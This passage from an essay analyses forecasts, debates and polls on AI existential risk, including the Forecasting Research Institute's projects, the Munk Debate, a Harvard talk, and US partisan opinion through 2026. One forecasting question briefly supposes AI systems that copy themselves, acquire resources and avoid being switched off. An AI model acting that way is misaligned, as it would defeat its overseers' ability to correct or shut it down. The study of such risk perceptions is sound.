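In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and a single topic. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls among 22 participants. Eleven were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, whom the institute had picked from the tournament because their estimates were very low. The other eleven were worried experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other people in the effective altruism community. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project,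 and the median worried participant spent 31.

The two groups forecast the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that keeps the population or the economy at a tiny fraction of today's level for at least a million years. A future in which AI takes control but leaves billions of people alive wouldn't count, so the results don't show how far apart the groups were on loss of control, which AI Impacts included in its question.

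| Median forecast for 2100 | More worried group | Less worried group | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, before discussion | 6% | 0.5% | 5.5 | 12 |
| Tournament, after | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 8 |
| Collaboration, before | 25% | 0.1% | 24.9 | 250 |
| Collaboration, after | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 167 |

The worried group's median fell by 5 points, but many participants said that the arguments hadn't caused their updates. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the attention that AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after GPT-4. These three took other people's alarm as a sign that the world was more likely to address the danger, whereas in a cascade they would have taken it as a sign that the danger was greater. Six people are far too few to show how common this reaction was, but it is a reason to expect that the surge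 moved opinion less than a simple cascade model would predict.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. Karger said he had seen no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement where 50 to 100 had not.

### The search for a deciding question

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to look for "cruxes", questions that would mostly be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the long-run risk. If the groups disagreed because one expected much faster progress by 2030, for example, much of the dispute should be settled by then.

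No short-run question came close to explaining most of the gap. One of the best was whether independent testers would conclude by 2030 that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opposed participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by roughly 5%.

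The expected change was so small because the skeptics gave this finding only about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. A 1% chance of a 0.9-point rise adds less than a hundredth of a percentage point on average. If the finding did occur, their estimate would be ten times as high but still far below the worried group's 20%.

The worried group also said that a war between major powers would change their estimates a lot, probably because it would speed up investment in AI. Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would assume that trusted colleagues had learned something new, though social pressure could also play a part. Both groups were therefore open to following others, but mostly people they already trusted.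 If everyone waits for their peers to change their minds first, a group's view may stay the same even when many of its members would be willing to change theirs.

### The rival views of the long run

The groups agreed about much despite their different risk estimates. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant areas, and the worried group gave 88%. Many skeptics also thought their own risk estimates were worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

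The two groups came closest to agreeing when the institute asked about the next thousand years. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or a very large drop in human wellbeing. Karger concludes that the groups disagree mainly about when AI will become dangerous. But the question both allowed more time and counted outcomes less severe than extinction, so the combined figure can't show whether the skeptics expected the same disasters later or expected milder ones.

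Participants traced the rest of the disagreement to how long AI would take to far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Behind these disagreements were broader differences in how the two groups reasoned. The skeptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group reasoned from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and thought a more intelligent newcomer could do the same to us.

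These starting points help explain why sharing evidence did so little. If two people agree about how strongly each new fact points towards danger, they multiply their odds by the same number, and the ratio between their odds stays the same. To converge, they would need closer starting odds or evidence strong enough to bring both near 0% or 100%, and eight weeks of discussion provided neither. The podcast disagreements that Koçak and colleagues analysed were likewise mostly about causes and forecasts.

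### What forecasters did after 2023

The institute called back a few of the tournament's participants in May 2023, after GPT-4's release, and most kept their forecasts, according to Astral Codex Ten. By contrast, the crowd estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, rose from 6% in summer 2022 to 15% a year later. That rise could reflect new users as well as changed minds, but the small groups the institute studied may have been unusually settled in their views.

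Later events gave the superforecasters more reason to reconsider. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions that now have answers. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. One of these outcomes was a gold-medal score by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

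Both groups, especially the superforecasters, underestimated AI progress. But the experts were further off on some other subjects, such as the cost of clean hydrogen, and the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Participants' accuracy on short-run questions also had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk, so the results don't show which group is right about extinction.

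Faster progress alone probably wouldn't close the gap on extinction either. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The median superforecaster's estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. The experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%, which was six times the superforecasters' new figure.

The institute now surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In spring 2026 it repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these averages for people who answered both times:

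| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters narrowed from 0.36 to 0.17 points, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. If artificial general intelligence arrives this century, superforecasters' median date for it is now 2047 and experts' is 2050. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected a similar milestone 14 years later than experts did. The definitions and the experts were different, so we can't calculate the exact change, but the reversal is hard to explain by wording alone.

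This looks like two groups learning from the same news about AI's abilities. It doesn't show whether they have moved closer on extinction, because the importance question doesn't measure whether people expect the effects to be good or bad. In the same survey, 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. In 2023, the skeptics and the worried group already agreed that powerful AI was coming this century, but their estimates of the risk of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

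### Disagreement without copying or hardening

The superforecasters in the mixed teams could see that people who had studied AI were much more worried than they were. Their median estimate still fell, whereas copying those people would have raised it towards 3% or 6%. The experts did not simply copy the superforecasters either, since after four months their estimate was still eight times as high. An informational cascade happens only when people set aside their own evidence, and few participants in either project seem to have done that.

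The projects are a weaker test of reputational cascades. One participant remembered his tournament teammates as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, so he had little reputation to lose by disagreeing with them.

Polarization describes the results no better. The worried groups' estimates fell in both projects, whereas polarization would have raised them. The skeptics' estimates moved by tiny amounts, away from the other side in the tournament and towards it in the collaboration. Like-minded teams may have become more extreme in the second stage of the tournament before the mixed teams moderated their views, but comparing only the first and last forecasts would not show this. A bounded-confidence model would predict the lack of movement, but not that participants would spend weeks learning the other side's arguments.

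People can therefore keep disagreeing without herding or becoming more polarized. The institute can't say how common this is among AI researchers, because it recruited volunteers for the tournament and, for the collaboration, chose people who disagreed strongly.

### The Munk Debate

Audiences may be easier to persuade than people who have spent years on a subject. On 22 June 2023, in Toronto, Bengio and Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research and development "poses an existential threat". LeCun argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute who was not involved in the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. The audience voted before and after the debate.

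Before the debate, 67% supported the motion. The final figure is less certain because the voting system broke down at the end, according to the LessWrong post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. The organisers asked people to vote by email instead, and it is unclear how many did. They first showed a result of 61% in favour and 39% against, but a comment under the post says they later updated the tally. The organiser, Munk Debates (2023), puts the change at 3%, which would make the final vote about 64% in favour, while the blog Global Nerdy reports a 4% gain for LeCun and Mitchell's side. The organiser's figure seems the best one to use.

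LeCun and Mitchell won by the usual rules of such debates, because they gained votes. But even if a random sample of 1,000 audience members had replied by email, chance alone could have moved the result by 3 points in either direction. The people who replied may also have differed from those who didn't.

The published totals show a net change of 3 points, but they don't show how many people changed their minds. The organiser's summary gives that number as only 3%, but the totals would be the same if 13% had switched from yes to no and 10% from no to yes. Before the debate, 92% of the audience said they could change their minds.

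The debate's audience leaned towards concern and became slightly less concerned, if it moved at all. Group polarization would have made it more concerned, but the debate isn't a strong test of that, because the audience listened to two evenly matched teams and didn't talk to one another. The debate mostly shows that hearing both sides for an evening didn't split the audience further or bring it together.

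### The Harvard talk

The clearest shift came at a Harvard event on 11 March 2026 with one main speaker, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

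In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience at a public event to estimate the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 kept them the same. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the shift because people chose from seven ranges, so a few people near the middle changing their answers could move the median by a whole range.

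| How much people had heard about the arguments | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers moved most, and none of the ten self-described experts moved up. "Expert" meant someone who had heard or read a lot about the arguments, not necessarily an AI researcher. If these ten had been as likely to move up as the people who knew "a great deal", there would still have been about an 8% chance that none of them did. Two experts moved down, but the pattern across all the groups is much stronger evidence. However, Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and someone who had just found the talk eye-opening might have decided that they had known little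 beforehand.

Ordinary persuasion explains the Harvard result more simply than group polarization does. The audience was already very worried, with 93% agreeing that extinction risk should be a global priority, and it became more worried and more confident, as a polarizing group would. But the people in a polarizing group persuade one another, whereas at Harvard most of the arguments came from Soares. Persuasion also explains the difference between newcomers and experts, because people who already knew his arguments had little reason to change their minds on hearing them again. Kestin's questions gave the audience some of the other side, but no opponent had equal time to argue against Soares.

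Social comparison may still have contributed, since people could hear from the questions and reactions around them that others were worried. Some may also have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted, although the survey was anonymous. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and they didn't ask again later, so the rise could have faded within a week. To separate these explanations, a study would need to randomly assign people to hear Soares alone, hear him debate a skeptic, or discuss the subject without a speaker, and then ask for their estimates again months later.

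## Public opinion: level, spread and party lines

The Harvard audience had chosen to spend an evening on AI risk, so its views may not be typical of the public. But pollsters have asked representative samples of Americans the same questions about AI several times since 2021. The responses, like those from researchers, can show whether the typical view moved, opinions spread out, or groups moved further apart. These polls cover only the United States, and opinion elsewhere may have changed differently.

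### General concern rose once, in 2023

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results for six years. The last column below is the standard deviation of the answers, with "more excited" counted as −1, "equally" as 0 and "more concerned" as 1.

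| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 0.72 |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 0.69 |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 0.67 |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 0.68 |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 0.67 |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 0.66 |

The share of respondents who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points between Pew Research Center's 2022 and 2023 surveys. The first took place in mid-December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the second in the week ending 6 August 2023, two months after the extinction statement (*American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026). The rise therefore falls almost exactly within the surge. The share has since stayed between 50% and 52%, and differences that small could easily be due to chance.

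The public's typical answer moved, while AI researchers' median estimate of extinction risk stayed at 5%. The spread of the public's answers shrank slightly, partly because answers automatically bunch up when they move towards one end of a short scale. The share of enthusiasts also halved, whereas a split into two camps should have moved people from the middle towards both ends.

This pattern looks more like a cascade of worry than anything in the surveys of researchers does. It also fits a simpler explanation, that millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time and drew their own conclusions. An informational cascade should be fragile, but this concern has lasted three years. Continued worrying news about AI may have sustained it, however. Much of the concern may also be about things other than extinction, such as jobs. In 2026, 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over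 the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

Older people reacted more strongly to the surge. Concern rose from 45% in 2022 to 61% in 2023 among people aged 65 and over, and from 29% to 42% among adults under 30. In the younger group, it then slipped to 39% in 2024 and climbed to 55% in 2026. The gap between the two groups grew from 12 points in 2021 to 20 in 2024, which suggested that the generations were separating, but it later shrank to 4 points.

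### Worry about extinction fell and then recovered

Since April 2023, the polling company YouGov has asked people how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

| Date | Very concerned | Somewhat | Not very | Not at all | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 19% | 27% | 23% | 17% | 13% |
| November 2023 | 18% | 25% | 24% | 23% | 11% |
| April 2026 | 18% | 27% | 22% | 16% | 18% |

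YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults the question on 3 April, less than a week after the pause letter's release, and another 1,989 that November. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens around the beginning of April. The share who were "very" or "somewhat" concerned was 46%, then 43%, then 45%.

The share who were concerned was lower between 2023 and spring 2026. MarketingProfs reports that it was 36% in late 2024, and YouGov found 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June. Each poll had about 1,100 respondents, so the 9-point rise from late 2024 to spring 2026 is too large to attribute to chance. The earlier fall is less certain, because the 2023 polls in the table sampled all adults and the later ones sampled only citizens.

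Some of the worry in 2023 may have depended on publicity and faded with it. Pew's broader measure didn't fall in 2024, so people seem to have kept their general unease about AI while worrying less about its most extreme outcome. YouGov has no answers to its question from before the pause letter, so its polling can't show whether the surge raised worry about extinction.

The spread of answers hardly changed. Numbered from 1 to 4, leaving out "not sure", the answers had a standard deviation of 1.04 in April 2023, 1.07 that November and 1.03 in April 2026. An even split between "very" and "not at all" would give a standard deviation of 1.5. The most common answer in all three polls was "somewhat concerned".

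Opinion within different groups was also similar by April 2026.

| Group, April 2026 | Very concerned | Somewhat | Not very | Not at all | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 21% | 31% | 24% | 12% | 12% |
| Independents | 15% | 23% | 23% | 17% | 22% |
| Republicans | 18% | 30% | 18% | 17% | 17% |
| Aged 18–29 | 15% | 28% | 27% | 8% | 22% |
| Aged 30–44 | 18% | 25% | 18% | 20% | 19% |
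| Aged 45–64 | 19% | 29% | 19% | 17% | 16% |
| Aged 65 and over | 17% | 27% | 24% | 17% | 15% |
| No college degree | 20% | 26% | 19% | 13% | 22% |
| College degree | 14% | 29% | 27% | 21% | 10% |

In a follow-up poll in April 2023, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. In 2026, the figures were 43% and 44%. Young people had also been less worried than older people about AI in daily life, and that gap had nearly closed by 2026 too.

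Graduates and non-graduates were about equally likely to be concerned, at 43% and 46%. But 48% of graduates said they were not concerned, compared with 32% of non-graduates, who more often said they weren't sure. Excluding the "not sure" answers would produce a gap in concern of about 12 points, mostly because fewer non-graduates gave an opinion.

### How a prepared sentence can look like consensus

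In July 2023 YouGov polled voters for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours stricter regulation of AI, and 70% agreed with the extinction statement. People who have no opinion on a subject tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding sentence when asked about it, which survey researchers call acquiescence. This may partly explain why the poll appears to show a stronger consensus than anyone has found among researchers.

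Suppose 40% of voters have thought about extinction from AI and agree that it should be a global priority, 20% have thought about it and disagree, and 40% have no opinion. If three-quarters of those without an opinion agree with whatever sentence they read, the pollster will report 70% agreement. If the pollster had instead used a sentence dismissing the danger, 50% would have agreed. Neither result would mean that a majority had thought about the question and reached that answer.

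The extinction statement is also easy to accept because respondents don't have to give a probability or choose between preventing extinction and spending money on something else. YouGov's question about concern let respondents choose among several degrees, and fewer than half chose even "somewhat concerned" in 2023.

That question is also ambiguous, because someone might be very concerned about the end of humanity because it would be so terrible, yet think it extremely unlikely. Naming a cause also seems to increase worry. In the follow-up poll, YouGov first asked about human extinction in general, and 43% were concerned. Later, 66% of the same people were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, although anyone worried about that should also be worried about extinction in general. AI ranked fifth of nine possible causes, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change.

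Wording doesn't always make a big difference. The same poll randomly gave people one of three questions about a six-month pause. Support was 57% with no arguments attached, 61% when the question cited the pause letter's fears, and 60% when it also cited the critics. The company had also worried that asking about extinction straight after a question mentioning "profound risks to society and humanity" might have affected the original answers. When it asked about extinction before the pause, it again found 46% concerned.

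Poll results from 2026 vary widely. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. In September, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported that 63% feared this outcome, and Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of it. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

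The wordings "likely", "at least a moderate risk" and "concerned about a potential threat" would produce different totals even on the same day, so lining these polls up by date would make it look as if opinion had changed dramatically in four months. Worry may still have grown between June and September, when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought the subject back into the news.

People who worry about extinction don't necessarily give it much thought. In the poll Jain describes, 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction was likely but did not name AI. Only about 2% both thought AI was likely to cause extinction and named it as a top issue. A computer scientist at Quinnipiac observed that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

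Opinions held this lightly can change quickly when somebody gives people a reason, as they did among the newcomers at Harvard.

### Several kinds of opinion

Averages could hide groups of people who think about AI in completely different ways. Latent class analysis, a close relative of the method Bao, Calice and Brossard used on AI scientists, looks for such groups. Before the surge, Bao, Krause and colleagues (2022), in *Whose AI?*, applied it to a national survey of 2,700 Americans and found five groups:

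- The negative thought the risks outweighed the benefits.
- The ambivalent saw high risks and high benefits.
- The tepid saw slightly more benefit than risk.
- The ambiguous saw moderate amounts of both.
- The indifferent saw little of either.

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) grouped 5,255 people from Pew's August 2024 survey by their answers to nine questions. Six measured concern about particular problems, such as biased decisions, impersonation and job losses, and three covered general feelings, trust in AI and views on regulation.

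| Class | Share | Typical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Near the top of the scale on the six concerns |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned"; most distrust AI with important decisions and want more regulation |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned"; many unsure about trust and regulation |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Widely scattered; 44% more excited than concerned |

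Four classes described the answers far better than two. The Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra classes, fell from 103,665 with two classes to 98,939 with four (lower is better). But it kept improving up to seven classes, the most that Rafe and colleagues tried. They chose four partly because a fifth class would have contained only 1.5% of people, so the exact number is a judgement.

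Three of the four classes differ mainly in how worried they are, so they may just be points along a continuous range. Despite its name, the "ambivalent" class has the most enthusiasts, and it contains only about a tenth of the public. The best evidence on types of opinion therefore shows a majority who are worried to different degrees and a small, mixed minority. None of the nine questions mentioned extinction, though, and opinions on that could be divided differently.

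We can't tell from the two studies whether the surge changed the types, because they used different questions. Both found large groups besides enthusiasts and opponents, as Bao, Calice and Brossard did among AI scientists.

### Why parties matter

Most people don't have time to study AI policy, and many take cues from their party instead. When the leaders of two parties publicly take opposite sides, their supporters learn which position goes with their party and begin to adopt it. Those who follow politics closely usually hear the cue first. If both parties' leaders say similar things, or say nothing, supporters lack that cue and their opinions line up less with party.

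In the earlier theories' terms, party cues can start local cascades in opposite directions. They can also change survey answers without changing anyone's expectations about AI, because some people answer to express loyalty to their party.

The dispute of 2023 gave Americans few cues about where their party stood. Elon Musk signed the pause letter and Marc Andreessen ridiculed the warnings, but both supported Donald Trump in 2024. Neither Hinton nor LeCun spoke for a party. If the public mostly follows party leaders, the surge should have left Democrats and Republicans no further apart than before.

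Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in 2021 and 2023. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) puts the gap on Pew's question about AI in daily life at about 15 points in both years. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that the parties were about equally concerned by 2025. Between 2023 and 2025, concern fell by 9 points among Republicans, to 50%, and rose from 46% to 51% among Democrats.

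Climate change is a useful comparison because Hinton and Ng had held up climate science as a model of expert consensus. Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, used a national panel from 2023 to 2025 to compare Americans' views of different kinds of scientists. People rated AI scientists lowest, mainly because they thought AI research was having unintended consequences. But political ideology predicted their views of AI scientists much less well than their views of climate scientists.

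The American public was not divided by party on AI in 2023, even though experts disagreed openly. It is divided by party on climate change, where experts largely agree. Expert disagreement is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to polarize the public.

Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, still found almost no partisan difference about risk in October 2025. In their University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults, 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society. The parties differed more on federal funding for AI research, which 54% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans supported.

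### Where a partisan gap has opened

By 2026 the parties disagreed about some questions much more than others. Pew groups independents who lean towards a party with that party, but YouGov doesn't, so YouGov's partisans are probably more committed and the party gaps in its polls may look a little wider.

| Question | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Pollster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023 | 46% | 59% | Pew Research Center |
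| | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | Pew Research Center |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 54% | 70% | Pew Research Center |
| | February 2026 | 74% | 61% | Pew Research Center |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | Pew Research Center |
| | February 2026 | 65% | 53% | Pew Research Center |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | April 2026 | 52% | 48% | YouGov |
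| AI will reduce the number of jobs | April 2026 | 72% | 56% | YouGov |
| AI should be more regulated | April 2026 | 83% | 77% | YouGov |
| Supports the federal government blocking state AI laws | April 2026 | 21% | 43% | YouGov |
| AI's risks are "very serious" | September 2026 | 53% | 29% | YouGov |

The April 2026 poll included about 300 to 360 people from each party, so chance alone could produce a gap between parties of up to roughly 10 points. The small differences on extinction and regulation may be due to chance, but the differences on jobs and state laws are almost certainly real.

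Party positions reversed most sharply on trust in the government. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Republicans were 16 points more doubtful than Democrats in 2024, while Democrats were 13 points more doubtful in 2026. The presidency passed from Joe Biden to Trump between those dates, and people generally trust the government more when their own party runs it, so the swing probably reflects the change of president more than views on AI. Confidence in AI companies changed in a similar way, but by less.

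The gap over state laws looks more like a response to a specific cue, Trump's December 2025 order directing federal officials to challenge state AI laws. Four months later, Republicans were twice as likely as Democrats to support the federal government blocking such laws. But 28% of Republicans opposed this and another 28% weren't sure, so many had not adopted the president's position.

About four in five Republicans and a similar share of Democrats wanted more regulation of AI in April 2026, and almost nobody in either party wanted less. The parties disagree about who should write the rules and whom to trust to enforce them. An NBC News poll from early 2026 suggests that voters didn't clearly favor either party on the issue: 20% thought Republicans handled AI better, 19% thought Democrats did, and most of the rest said neither or that the two were about the same.

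Clearer signs of a split over the danger itself appeared in September 2026. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the share was 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives. The same month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans over whether AI's risks are very serious.

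On the question about AI ending humanity, concern rose 19 points among liberals, while conservatives' views did not move. In classic polarization, conservatives would have become less worried. The two groups still overlap a great deal. If we took 100 liberals and 100 conservatives, we could form 83 liberal-conservative pairs who agreed on whether they were concerned. If liberals are about a quarter of adults, their rise would have added about 5 points to the national figure, so the public could have become both more worried and more divided by ideology.

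Public figures gave partisans cues to follow that autumn. On 14 September Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Common Dreams reported on 16 September that Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were rules to prevent grave harm. In Congress, Democrats wrote two of the three main bills on frontier AI, Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act.

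But the cues were mixed. Trump announced a task force on superintelligence in October and said in early November "I don't mind guardrails", then told foreign leaders two weeks later that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". The third bill, the SAFE AI Act, has a Republican backer. Leading the Future, a political fund that began in 2025 with more than $100 million from technology industry backers, supports candidates from both parties, so its spending does little to help voters tell the parties apart on AI.

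YouGov found conservatives' worry within a point of its 2023 level, which suggests that Republicans did not take Trump's "hoax" remark as a cue, though the poll may have come too early to show any effect. Among liberals, a party cue is only one possible explanation. Democrats were already more worried about jobs in April, and their concern on Pew's question had been rising since 2021, when 31% were more concerned than excited. Some liberals may also have come to distrust AI because they distrust the companies and politicians promoting it.

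Partisans can differ more in how strongly they feel than in what they want. In October, the Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that worries about AI crossed party lines and that 64% of Americans thought it was developing too fast. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. These disagreements are much milder than those between Hinton and LeCun.

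There is even less sign of a party split over data centers. In November 2026, voters sided against them in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, by CNBC's count. Ballots don't record a voter's party, but opponents of data centers must have drawn support from both parties unless almost all these votes took place in communities dominated by one.
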